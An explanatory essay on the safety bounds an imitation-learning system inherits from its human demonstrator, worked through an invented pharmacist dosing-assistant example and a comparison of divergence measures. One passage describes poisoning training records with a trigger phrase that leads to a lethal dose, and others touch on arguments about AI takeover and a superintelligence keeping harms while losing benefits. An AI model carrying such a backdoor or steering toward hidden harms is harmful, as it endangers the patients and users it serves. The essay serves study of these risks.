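# Formal safety guarantees an imitator inherits from its human demonstrator

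## What it means to inherit a safety guarantee

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula that rewards it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trace its use from early self-driving cars and helicopter flight to present-day robotics. They add that it also offers a way to study language models, which learn to continue text as its writers did.

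One hope for imitation is that if a careful person almost never does something dangerous, a system that imitates that person will almost never do it either. Since about 2010, several research groups have proved theorems of this kind. Each theorem gives an upper limit on the harm the imitator does, based on the harm the person does, but it holds only under certain conditions, and most of the difficulty lies in those conditions.

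### The pharmacist case and the basic terms

In an invented example, a health service runs a text line where patients ask pharmacists how much of a medicine to take. The service trains an assistant on the records, then lets it answer in the pharmacists' place. The pharmacists give a dangerous answer in one consultation in a million. This rate and the example's other numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and real pharmacists may do better or much worse.

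The pharmacists are the demonstrator, the person or group whose behaviour the system copies. Their policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after each history. Suppose a parent writes that her child has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give. The pharmacists' policy might put probability 0.7 on asking for the child's weight, 0.25 on answering from the child's age and 0.05 on sending the parent to a doctor. The assistant is the imitator, a system trained to choose actions with the same probabilities. The environment is everything the pharmacist or assistant does not control, such as who writes in and what they reply.

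An episode is one complete run of the task, here one consultation. A harm event is a set of histories that count as harmful, such as all consultations in which the patient receives a dose likely to injure them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) allows an event to be almost any set of histories, so harm can depend on the whole conversation, not just one message. The demonstrator's harm rate, p, is the probability that the harm event occurs in one episode when the demonstrator acts throughout. For the pharmacists, p = 0.000001.

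The most common training method, behaviour cloning, treats copying as prediction. The system reads the history up to some point and assigns a probability to each action the pharmacist might take next. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the pharmacist took, and the average penalty is called the log loss. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.36 for a probability of 0.7, about 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero.

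Averaged over unlimited data, no set of probabilities has a lower log loss than the demonstrator's own. That minimum is usually above zero. For example, where the pharmacists split evenly between two answers, even a perfect copy has a log loss of about 0.69 each time. Log loss alone therefore does not show how close the imitator is to the demonstrator. The excess over the minimum would show this, but nobody knows the minimum exactly.

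### The shape of the bounds

The theorems differ a great deal in what they assume, but they have roughly this form:

imitator's harm rate ≤ F(p, d)

Here d is the learning error, the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole episodes, and F is a function that ideally returns p when d is zero. The learning error adds to p in some theorems and multiplies it in others, which makes a large difference for rare harms. An added error of one in a thousand would allow the assistant about a thousand times the pharmacists' harm rate, while a factor of two would allow two dangerous answers in a million.

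The distance has to concern whole episodes because the harm event does. The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each thing that happens in it: the environment supplies the factors for the patient's messages, and the policy supplies the factors for the replies. Divide the probability of an episode under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator, and the environment's factors cancel:

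P_im(episode) / P_dem(episode) = product over all steps of im(action | history) / dem(action | history)

The cancellation explains why imitation theory needs so few assumptions about the world. As Cohen and colleagues observe, an imitator has to learn only how the demonstrator responds, not how its environment works.

### Why a perfect copy inherits every bound at once

If the imitator's probabilities equal the demonstrator's after every history, then every factor in the product above is 1, so each possible episode has the same probability under both. The probability of a harm event is the sum of the probabilities of the episodes in it, so the imitator's harm rate is exactly p. The same argument works for any event. Average cost is also the same for both, whatever costs are assigned to the episodes and however large they are, provided the demonstrator's average exists.

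The copy inherits the guarantee if it matches the demonstrator after every history that can arise when the demonstrator acts, because it then never reaches any other history. But the histories that can arise include some that occur once in a billion consultations, and a training record will contain almost none of those.

The argument also requires that an action have the same effect whether the demonstrator or the imitator chooses it. Cohen and colleagues call such an environment fair, and they remark that it is unclear what imitation achieves without this condition. The pharmacist case could easily fail to meet it. A patient who would have questioned an odd dose from a person might take it from a machine without question, and then the same words would lead to different rates of injury.

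The result is attractive because nobody had to write a list of harms. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of a proposal from its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its designers left crashes out of the objective. A perfect copy of a human trader would cause crashes as often as the trader does, whether or not anyone had thought of them. Likewise, the health service might define harm as an overdose and overlook answers that lead a patient to stop taking a second medicine. If pharmacists rarely give such answers, a perfect copy of them will rarely give them too.

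Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, formalizes this by splitting the true value of an action into an explicit part U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which the designer did not. He assumes only that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit value is at least −k for some number k. Exact imitation then achieves an average true value of at least the demonstrator's average U minus k, for every implicit part that meets the assumption. The blog post *When to use quantilization* gives the reasoning behind the assumption, which is that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make.

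Carey also proves that if implicit gains and losses can both be unlimited, any strategy that differs at all from the demonstrator's can do infinitely badly. Suppose pharmacists recommend tablets and syrup equally often, and the imitator recommends tablets 51% of the time. If an unforeseen effect makes each tablet recommendation lose M and each syrup recommendation gain M, the pharmacists' gains and losses cancel, but the imitator loses 0.02M on average, and M can be arbitrarily large. If unforeseen effects can only cause losses, and the pharmacists' average loss is at most k, then a tablet recommendation can lose at most 2k, and the imitator's average loss is at most 1.02k.

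Which version fits depends on the task. *When to use quantilization* favours the unlimited version for fully general, autonomous systems, whose actions might have vast consequences, good or bad. The losses-only version seems more accurate for a dosing assistant, where a small departure from the demonstrator does limited damage if it is small when measured as a ratio.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the perfect-copy argument to its extreme. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator will likely imitate well. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends almost entirely on what "imitates well" means. An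 imitator can match ordinary behaviour very closely on average and still be far off in the rare situation where it matters.

Early imitation theory bounded average cost, so it did little to address rare catastrophes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound. One mistake can take the imitator into situations missing from its training data, where it makes more mistakes, so the bound on its cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, then gave a training method with a guarantee for the situations that the learner's own behaviour creates. All of this work assumed a limit on how bad a single outcome could be. AI safety researchers later asked about harms with no such limit. Cohen and colleagues argue that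 a rise in the probability of a devastating event from one in a billion to 1% should worry people far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, since people keep such events very rare for good reason. Their theorem, for an imitator that can hand decisions back to the demonstrator, bounds the probability of a bad event however bad it is.

### Between a perfect copy and a deployed system

No trained assistant is a perfect copy, partly because its training record is finite. If the health service has 100,000 recorded consultations and one answer in a million is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous answers in the record is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that it contains none. The assistant can learn common replies well from this record, but how much probability it puts on rare dangerous ones depends mostly on how it generalizes. Foster and colleagues prove that the imitator's shortfall in average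 reward shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows, and that it scales with the range of possible rewards. Their main analysis assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the learner considers.

More data of the same sort may not help with unfamiliar situations, such as when a new medicine comes onto the market after the records end. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good predictor in a new setting must give real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. This is sensible for a forecast, but it means that a system that acts by sampling from the forecast might give a dangerous answer. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

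The guarantee also depends on what the operator does with the imitator afterwards. The health service might have it draft twenty answers and send the one that a scoring program rates most helpful. Each draft comes from the imitator's distribution, but the selected answer does not, and if the scoring program happens to favour dangerous answers, the harm rate can rise up to twentyfold. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of outputs, keeps this kind of departure within a known factor.) Or the service might train the assistant further to raise its average rating from patients, which is a routine step. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as systems trained for reward, with a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts. The penalty keeps the final system close to the imitator, but they show that it may not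 keep the system close to the people the imitator copied.

Even a perfect copy will be expected to give more dangerous answers as it handles more consultations, because p is a rate per consultation. If p is one in a million, ten million consultations a year bring an expected ten dangerous answers, whether the pharmacists or the copy handle them. If the copy is imperfect, every running instance can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand pharmacists make many of their mistakes separately.

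### Relative and absolute safety

All of these bounds compare the imitator with its demonstrator. A guarantee of "at most twice the demonstrator's harm rate" is excellent if that rate is one in a million and worthless if it is one in ten, though the mathematics is valid in both cases. Foster and colleagues state that their expert is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. If the reference book on every pharmacist's desk prints the wrong maximum dose for one drug, a perfect copy of the pharmacists will repeat the error exactly as often as they do, and patients will be harmed even though the guarantee holds.

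In their work on reward training, Cohen and colleagues require only that people can trust the demonstrator to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The demonstrator does not have to be admirable in general. For example, a pharmacist who is curt and slow to reply would be acceptable as long as they dispense the right doses.

An objection from the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* is harder to answer. The opening post proposes recording a group of people at a computer, learning their joint policy, and running many copies much faster than a person thinks. One commenter replies that humans, and hence imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. This matters because p depends on the demonstrator's environment. The pharmacists' rate of one in a million comes from seeing ordinary patients at an ordinary pace. If a great many people try to talk the assistant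 into a lethal dose, the bound must use the rate at which the pharmacists themselves would give in under the same pressure, and the service's records of ordinary consultations don't show that rate.

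## Establishing how safe the demonstrator is

A bound of the form F(p, d) takes the demonstrator's harm rate, p, as given, so anyone applying the bound has to supply it. For the invented pharmacists, p is one in a million by stipulation. A real health service would have to decide what to assume about its pharmacists and then look for evidence. Deciding what to assume is complicated because the theorems do not all state the assumption as a probability.

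### Three versions of the assumption

Jessica Taylor, whose quantilizer proposal MIRI summarized, puts the assumption as a limit on average cost. Each action a has an unknown cost c(a), which is zero or more. Cost could be, for instance, how much worse the action leaves things than doing nothing would, with zero for any action that leaves them no worse. The assumption is that the average cost is small under the base distribution, the distribution from which the system draws its candidate actions (here, the pharmacists' own):

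E_dem[c(a)] ≤ C

The harm rate p is the special case in which a harmful consultation costs 1 and any other costs 0. When costs vary with severity, a limit on the average still limits how often severe outcomes occur, because an outcome that costs M or more has a probability of at most C/M. If C is 0.0001 on a scale where a death costs 100, at most one consultation in a million leads to a death. The same C would also allow an injury of cost 1 once in every ten thousand consultations, so we cannot tell from C which kind of harm the pharmacists are causing, nor does C include any good they do.

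Carey's condition, which he calls k-adequacy, lets unstated benefits offset unstated harms. It requires only that E_dem[I(a)] ≥ −k, where I is the implicit value, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the pharmacists' replies calm anxious parents, an unstated benefit worth 5 units per consultation. The pharmacists could then do unstated harm worth 100 units to one patient in twenty and still be adequate with k = 0.

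In their work on reward training, Cohen and colleagues ask for a narrower kind of trust that involves no average. Their example of a trusted policy is randomly sampled humans. This trust is weaker than the other two versions because it covers only the bad outcomes at issue, but it is also stronger because their closing claim about preventing some behaviour X assumes that the demonstrators never attempt X. Pharmacists may well never attempt to poison a patient, but they do sometimes injure one by accident, so the service needs a number for how often this happens.

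### Hidden gains and hidden losses

Carey works out what k-adequacy guarantees under different limits on the implicit value. These guarantees differ once the imitator copies the demonstrator slightly wrong, as with the imitator that recommends tablets 51% of the time instead of half.

Suppose first that hidden gains cannot exceed some ceiling G, while hidden losses have no limit. Then G − I is never negative, and its average under the demonstrator is at most G + k. If the imitator takes no action more than r times as often as the demonstrator does, its average of G − I is at most r times as large. Rearranging gives:

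E_im[I(a)] ≥ −rk − (r − 1)G

Carey proves this for quantilizers, extending Taylor's result for G = 0, but the algebra needs only the limit r. In the tablet example, r is 1.02. With k = 1 and G = 100, the worst average hidden loss is 1 for a perfect copy and 3.02 for this imitator, and the ceiling on gains, G, accounts for 2 of that 3.02. Large gains can offset large losses in the demonstrator's average, and an imitator that takes the losing action more often than the demonstrator loses some of that offset.

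The bound is useless when r is infinite, which happens if the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never does. Such an action contributes nothing to the demonstrator's average, so k-adequacy puts no limit on how bad it is. An assistant that even rarely recommends a medicine no pharmacist would recommend therefore has no guarantee under this condition. Carey points out that the same problem affects methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrator. When actions form a continuum, the demonstrator gives each exact action probability zero, so picking any one of them makes r infinite.

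Now suppose that losses cannot exceed L but gains have no limit. An imitator can then go wrong by doing something too rarely. If syrup has a large unforeseen benefit that made up for the harm done by tablets, recommending syrup only 49% of the time loses some of that benefit. The imitator's behaviour is equivalent to following the pharmacists' policy 98% of the time and recommending tablets the other 2%, so its average hidden loss is at most 0.98k + 0.02L, or 2.98 when k = 1 and L = 100. A system that ignores the demonstrations and maximizes the stated goal also has a guarantee, since its hidden loss cannot exceed L. Carey concludes that the best guarantee comes from either that system or exact imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from a compromise between them.

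When gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. Carey's proof extends the tablet example to any action that the imitator chooses too often, a+, and any that it chooses too rarely, a−, with zero implicit value for everything else:

I(a+) = −α / dem(a+)  and  I(a−) = +α / dem(a−)

The demonstrator's gains and losses again cancel, so the demonstrations are adequate for every k, however strict. The imitator's average is α multiplied by im(a−)/dem(a−) − im(a+)/dem(a+). This difference is zero for an exact copy but negative for this imitator, and α can be arbitrarily large, so the imitator's average can be arbitrarily low. Better evidence about the demonstrator would not help, because the demonstrator's average is already perfect in this construction.

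Taylor's practical version of this worry was that ordinary actions might have huge remote effects, good or bad, through long chains of consequences. For example, a reply that sends a parent to the doctor puts another car on the road and changes who sits next to whom in the waiting room. Suppose that each of the pharmacists' replies is equally likely to do 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm in this way. Their average effect is zero, but their average cost is 500, because cost counts only harm. A guarantee that the imitator's average cost is at most twice the demonstrator's would then permit a system whose every reply does 1,000 units of harm.

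Taylor left open how serious this is in practice. It seems to depend on whether the system can predict the remote effects of its replies. If it cannot, its copying errors should affect good and bad replies about equally. Taylor was concerned with a superintelligence that could predict those effects. If it also selected its actions for some goal, it might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

The unlimited case does not arise for a harm event, which either happens or doesn't. If I is −1 for a harmful consultation and 0 for any other, then k equals p, there are no hidden gains, and no loss is above 1. The first bound is then 1.02p and the second is 0.98p + 0.02, which for the pharmacists is about 20,000 times p. Both bounds are valid, but only the first is useful for a rare harm. But counting harms this way gives a death and a rash the same weight unless the service counts them as separate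 events.

### Counting clean episodes

The most direct evidence for a low harm rate is a long record with no harm in it. If the demonstrator's rate is p and episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A rate is hard to believe if it would make such a record very unlikely. With 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that limit, n episodes without harm would occur less than 5% of the time. For 100,000 harmless consultations, the limit is about three in 100,000, thirty times the pharmacists' supposed rate of one in a million. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the service needs about three million consultations without harm. At a thousand a day, that takes more than eight years, during which staff and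 medicines will change.

Pharmacists whose true rate is exactly one in a million would give three dangerous answers on average in three million consultations, and have only a 5% chance of passing this test by giving none. Pharmacists with a true rate of one in ten million would pass about 74% of the time. A single dangerous answer raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the service would then need 4.7 million consultations to support the same claim.

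Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose the three million consultations come from a thousand pharmacists, and an answer is dangerous because the pharmacist giving it holds a mistaken belief. If the belief concerns a drug that comes up often, each pharmacist's thousands of consultations are close to one observation of whether that person holds it. The record then supports only the claim that at most about three pharmacists in a thousand do. A misprint in a reference book that they all use is worse still, because all their consultations together then count as a single observation.

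Researchers often have no count at all. In their experiment on reward training, Cohen and colleagues needed to know how often a human teacher would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. They argued that it was implausible for a teacher to do this in even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training. They are probably right, but this is a judgement. Supporting it by counting would require reading about 66,000 of these conversations and finding no example.

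### Harms missing from the record

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the harm. A patient who falls ill at home may never connect the illness with the advice, or may go to a hospital that does not tell the service. If only a share r of harms reaches the record, the rate of recorded harms is rp, and a record with none in it supports

p ≤ 3/(rn)

If one harm in ten is recorded, the service needs thirty million consultations. It could estimate part of r by adding known dangerous answers to the transcripts and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would test the reviewers only on the mistakes somebody thought to plant. It would not cover cases where a parent gave the wrong weight for a child, because those transcripts look fine.

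This weakens one of the main attractions of imitation, that a perfect copy inherits low rates even for harms nobody listed. Nobody can count a harm that nobody has defined, so r is effectively zero for such harms, and the service has no measurement of the rate the copy inherits. Carey fills the gap with his assumption about good teachers. That assumption is reasonable for harms the pharmacists know about and avoid by habit, but much less reassuring for an interaction between two medicines that researchers discover only years later, because the pharmacists had no reason to avoid it.

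### Whose behaviour the record contains

The demonstrator is often a group of people, so its harm rate is an average over members who may differ greatly. Suppose 999 of 1,000 pharmacists each give a dangerous answer once in ten million consultations, and the other one does so about once in 1,100. The group's rate is about one in a million, but that one pharmacist accounts for 90% of the dangerous answers.

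Over fresh consultations, a perfect copy of this group gives dangerous answers at the group's average rate. Within a conversation, however, it also copies the correlation between answers written by the same pharmacist. If we treat the rates above as rates per answer, then once a conversation contains a dangerous answer, there is a 90% chance that the careless pharmacist wrote it. The chance that the next answer is also dangerous rises to about one in 1,200, roughly 800 times the average rate, and a perfect copy will reproduce this increase. The rate per consultation already includes the effect as long as conversations start and end as they did in the record. The average for fresh consultations no longer applies if the operator keeps a single conversation open for months or begins new ones with text from old ones.

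Bad actors are a harsher version of the same problem. If a share s of the recorded consultations comes from someone who always gives dangerous answers, the demonstrator's rate becomes

(1 − s)p + s

Three such consultations among three million double the pharmacists' rate, and one in a record of 100,000 raises it elevenfold. The bounds still hold in both cases, but the demonstrator they apply to includes the saboteur.

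An attacker can also tie the harm to a signal. Suppose the planted consultations all contain a phrase that real patients never use, and each ends with a lethal dose. They barely raise the average rate, but the recorded behaviour after that phrase is lethal every time. The attacker can then use the phrase once the assistant is running, so the relevant p is the rate among the people who write in after launch, including the attacker.

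The service can reduce this risk by deleting dangerous consultations before training. If reviewers catch 90% of them, the remaining records match those of a demonstrator with about a tenth of the original harm rate. But the service must count the dangerous consultations before deleting them, because the filtered records will contain no known harms however dangerous the demonstrator was.

This kind of vetting suits a record with known authors. The formal results on reward training start from a history in which a trusted policy chose the early actions, and text from anonymous strangers does not obviously qualify. Cohen and colleagues give ChatGPT as the leading example of a system kept close to an approximation of a trusted policy, but they call that policy "somewhat trusted".

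### When people know who is answering

Even an accurate p can be the wrong number to use if the environment is not fair to the imitator. In work on imitators that ask for help, Cohen and colleagues apply the fairness condition to the demonstrator as well. Every history records who chose each action, and neither the environment's responses nor the demonstrator's choices may depend on that record. The bound on the probability of bad events requires this condition, but the results on how often the imitator asks for help and how close its choices come to the demonstrator's do not.

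Without fairness, the environment's factors no longer cancel from the probability ratio for an episode, and each of the patient's messages leaves behind an extra factor:

env(message | history, machine answered) / env(message | history, person answered)

These factors can make a perfect copy cause harm at a higher rate than its demonstrator. Suppose pharmacists send two dangerous doses per million consultations and patients question half of them in time, so one consultation in a million leads to injury. If patients question only a tenth of the doses from a machine, a perfect copy sends the same two dangerous doses but causes 1.8 injuries per million.

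A demonstrator's behavior can change when they supervise an assistant. A pharmacist who takes over a conversation that the assistant began may assume it has already asked about allergies, or may distrust it and check everything twice. In either case, the pharmacist no longer follows the policy that the service measured when pharmacists worked alone.

If harm is redefined as sending a dangerous dose, the calculation no longer depends on whether patients question the dose. But patients may also describe their symptoms differently to a machine, which changes what the assistant has to answer. It would be better to collect the record under the conditions of use. The service could tell all patients from the start that either a pharmacist or a program may be replying. The environment would then be roughly fair, and the measured rate would already include any effect of this uncertainty on patients'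 behavior.

### Human rates as a baseline

There is still a good case for using human harm rates as the standard. If the assistant did not answer, a pharmacist would, so the pharmacists' rate measures the risk patients would otherwise face. Human behaviour also contains information that would be very hard to write down. Cohen and colleagues argue that people have good reasons for keeping devastating events rare. If they are right, an imitator that keeps these events rare benefits from those reasons without anyone having to state them.

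But some harmful acts are rare only because people lack the opportunity. No pharmacist has ever given ten thousand patients the same wrong dose in one morning, because no one can answer that many messages in that time. This clean record is due more to the limits of a working day than to caution, and an assistant does not share those limits. The record also provides no evidence about situations the demonstrators have never faced, because n is then zero and the 3/n rule gives no upper bound.

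Human lapse rates are best known for frequent, ordinary work, where the danger is usually lowest, and least known for unusual situations. A large service could plausibly collect three million routine consultations about paracetamol. To learn how often pharmacists give in to patients determined to extract a lethal dose, it would have to stage the situation, with actors applying the same pressure that the assistant will face. Three thousand staged attempts without a lapse would support a rate of at most one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the bound from three million routine consultations without a lapse.

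## Choosing a measure of closeness that controls rare harm

Suppose the health service has settled on p = one in a million for the conditions in which its assistant will work. To calculate the bound F(p, d), it also needs a value for d, the learning error. Statisticians have many measures, called divergences, of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the choice of divergence matters when the harm is rare. A small value of one divergence can allow ten thousand times the pharmacists' harm rate, while a much larger value of another allows only ten times that rate.

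### Merging consultations into harm and no harm

A divergence compares the probabilities that the pharmacists and the assistant give to every possible consultation. We can turn this into a bound on harm by sorting the consultations into two bins, harm and no harm. The harm bin has probability p under the pharmacists and h under the assistant. Merging outcomes cannot increase a divergence, a result called the data processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves it for a family that includes or determines every measure below except total variation. The inequality also holds for total variation, because differences within a bin can cancel. For example, if the assistant recommends harmless tablets more often than the pharmacists and harmless syrup less often, the two differences cancel in the no-harm bin.

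So if the divergence over whole consultations is at most d, the divergence between (p, 1 − p) and (h, 1 − h) is also at most d. The only unknown in this inequality is h, and the largest h that satisfies it is the highest probability of harm the limit allows. Multiplying the pharmacists' probability of each harmful consultation by h/p and of each harmless one by (1 − h)/(1 − p) always gives an imitator that reaches this value. No proof can therefore improve the bounds below without further information about the imitator.

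### Measures that add to a rare harm

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all episodes e:

TV = ½ Σ |im(e) − dem(e)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the imitator and the demonstrator is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. The imitator's probability of harm, h, is therefore at most p + TV, where p is the demonstrator's. If p is one in a million, a TV of 0.01 allows a harm rate of up to 1.0001%, almost all of it from the TV term.

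The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio. It has two directions. The one from demonstrator to imitator averages over what the demonstrator does:

KL(dem‖im) = Σ dem(e) ln(dem(e)/im(e))

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. After merging, the inequality reads

p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ d

The first term is tiny because it is multiplied by p. The constraint is then roughly −ln(1 − h) ≤ d, so h can be as large as about 1 − e^(−d). With a limit of 0.01 nats, h can be as large as about 1%.

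Squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

H² = ½ Σ (√im(e) − √dem(e))²

Solving the two-outcome version exactly for H² = 0.01 gives 2.02%. A simpler bound, almost as tight here, is h ≤ (√p + √(2d))².

Papers differ on whether they include a factor of one half in their definitions of distance. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the Hellinger distance, while van Erven and Harremoës leave it out of both Hellinger distance and total variation. Without the factor, a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 allows about 1% harm instead of 2%. The base of the logarithm also matters, since some papers work in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

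With any of these three measures, the bound hardly changes if the pharmacists become a thousand times safer. If 1% of the assistant's behaviour shifts to something the pharmacists rarely do, the total variation is about 0.01, whether they do it once in a thousand consultations or once in a billion. KL(dem‖im) is at most about 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is at most about 0.005, and neither grows much as the pharmacists do it less often.

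### Measures built on the probability ratio

The opposite direction of KL averages over what the imitator does:

KL(im‖dem) = Σ im(e) ln(im(e)/dem(e))

After merging, h multiplies the logarithm of h/p, so harm that the assistant does often and the pharmacists do rarely now counts for more. There is no neat formula for the largest h, but a calculator gives 9.5% for a limit of 1 nat. A cruder bound shows how it depends on p:

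h ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so a much smaller p lowers the limit on h only modestly. If the pharmacists' rate falls a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, the exact limit on h falls from 9.5% to 5.9%.

An example from Van Erven and Harremoës shows how weak a limit of several nats can be. Restricting a distribution to an event of probability p gives a new distribution exactly ln(1/p) nats from the original. An assistant that gave a dangerous answer in every consultation, drawing dangerous consultations in the same proportions as the pharmacists, would therefore be only 13.8 nats from them. A limit above 13.8 nats provides no protection against a harm this rare.

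Chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides them by the demonstrator's probabilities:

χ² = Σ (im(e) − dem(e))² / dem(e)

For two outcomes this is (h − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which gives

h ≤ p + √(d·p(1 − p))

With a chi-squared of 1, the bound is about 0.1%. The bound shrinks with the square root of p, so if the pharmacists are a hundred times safer, the bound on the assistant is about ten times lower.

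Rényi divergence generalizes several of these measures through a number α, called its order:

D_α(im‖dem) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ im(e)^α dem(e)^(1−α)

For orders above 1, merging the outcomes and dropping the no-harm term leaves h^α p^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)d). Rearranged, this is

h ≤ (e^d · p)^((α−1)/α)

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), which uses the divergence to limit what a computation reveals about one person's data, lists the same inequality as "probability preservation". As α falls to 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL(im‖dem). At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). It never decreases as the order rises, so a limit of 1 nat is stricter at a higher order. That limit allows about 0.16% harm at order 2 and about 0.001% at order 10. Anyone who knows the divergence at several orders can use the one that gives the lowest bound. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) analyzes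 this choice and finds that the best order rises as the event gets rarer.

At order infinity, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the maximum probability ratio:

R = max im(e)/dem(e), so h ≤ R·p

With a maximum ratio of 10, the imitator causes harm in at most one consultation in 100,000, ten times the pharmacists' rate. Of the measures here, only the maximum ratio gives a bound that stays proportional to p however small p becomes.

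### The limits compared

For two demonstrators, the table gives the most harm that each limit allows. The last column shows how small the limit would have to be to guarantee at most twice the pharmacists' harm rate of one in a million.

| Measure and limit | Most harm, p = one in a million | Most harm, p = one in a billion | Limit needed for 2p, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 0.000001 |
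| KL(dem‖im) 0.01 nats | 1% | 1% | 0.0000003 nats |
| Squared Hellinger 0.01 | 2% | 2% | 0.00000009 |
| KL(im‖dem) 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0.0000004 nats |
| Chi-squared 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.000001 |
| Rényi, order 10, 1 nat | one in 100,000 | one in 51 million | 0.0001 nats |
| Maximum ratio 10 | one in 100,000 | one in 100 million | 2 |

The measures built on ratios do better in the first two columns of results, even though their limits look much looser. KL(im‖dem) has the highest figure in the table only because its limit is a hundred times that of KL(dem‖im). At a limit of 0.01 nats, it would allow 0.16%, compared with 1% for KL(dem‖im).

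The last column shows that every measure except the maximum ratio must be very small to guarantee that a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles. Such a doubling barely changes a sum over all consultations, whether the sum involves differences, logarithms or squares.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda judge a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% to be far worse than a rise from 1% to 2%. Ratio measures also fit this judgement better than total variation, which is 0.01 in both cases. KL(im‖dem) is 0.15 nats for the first rise and 0.004 for the second, and chi-squared is 100,000 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

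Converting between measures before bounding the harm can make the bound much looser. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by at most √(KL/2). Converting a KL(dem‖im) of 0.01 nats to total variation therefore gives a harm bound of 7%, while merging the outcomes directly gives 1%.

### Large ratios on harmless consultations

The maximum ratio is a demanding thing to limit. As in Carey's bound, one remark that no pharmacist would make is enough to make it infinite, even an odd but harmless greeting. An exact identity shows how much of this is unnecessary:

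h = p × (average of im(e)/dem(e) over harmful consultations)

This average uses the pharmacists' probabilities, and it requires them to put some probability on every harmful consultation that the assistant can produce. A ratio of a million on a greeting does not affect h. But using the identity requires a list of harms, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

A compromise is to allow large ratios as long as they are rare. For any threshold r,

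h ≤ r·p + (probability, when the assistant acts, that the ratio exceeds r)

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a version of this to make KL(im‖dem) usable. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ. The harm rate is then at most a fixed multiple of p, plus δ. But because δ is added to the bound, as total variation is, the result helps the health service only if δ is about one in a million or smaller. Checking by sampling that δ is this small would take millions of the assistant's replies, each with a known probability under the pharmacists' policy.

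### Why log loss controls the less useful direction

Added up over a whole consultation and averaged over the pharmacists' consultations, the excess of the log loss over its minimum is

E_dem[−ln im(e)] − E_dem[−ln dem(e)] = KL(dem‖im)

The environment's factors cancel here too, so lowering log loss lowers KL(dem‖im). This is one of the measures that bound the imitator's probability of a rare harm only by the demonstrator's probability plus an extra term. Foster, Block and Misra's theorem on log-loss cloning, which Sriraman and colleagues restate, bounds squared Hellinger distance, and that distance has the same weakness.

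Two faulty assistants show how the two directions of KL divergence differ. The first recommends a withdrawn medicine in 1% of consultations, which the pharmacists never do, and otherwise copies them perfectly. Its KL(dem‖im) is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and its KL(im‖dem) is infinite. The second never sends anyone to a doctor, although the pharmacists do so in 5% of consultations, and gives all its other replies slightly more often. Its KL(im‖dem) is only about 0.05 nats, and its KL(dem‖im) is infinite. Log loss therefore penalizes the second assistant without limit, because the record contains referrals. The withdrawn medicine never appears in the record, so log loss penalizes recommending it only through the 1% of probability taken from other replies.

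In their work on reward training, Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many candidate policies weighted by how well each has fitted the record, can be relied on only to make KL(dem‖im) small. To train on KL(im‖dem) instead, the service would have to estimate how likely a pharmacist would have been to give each reply the assistant produced. A pharmacist can usually tell whether a reply is acceptable, but KL(im‖dem) depends on how often they would have given it, and nobody can say whether that is once in ten thousand consultations or once in a billion.

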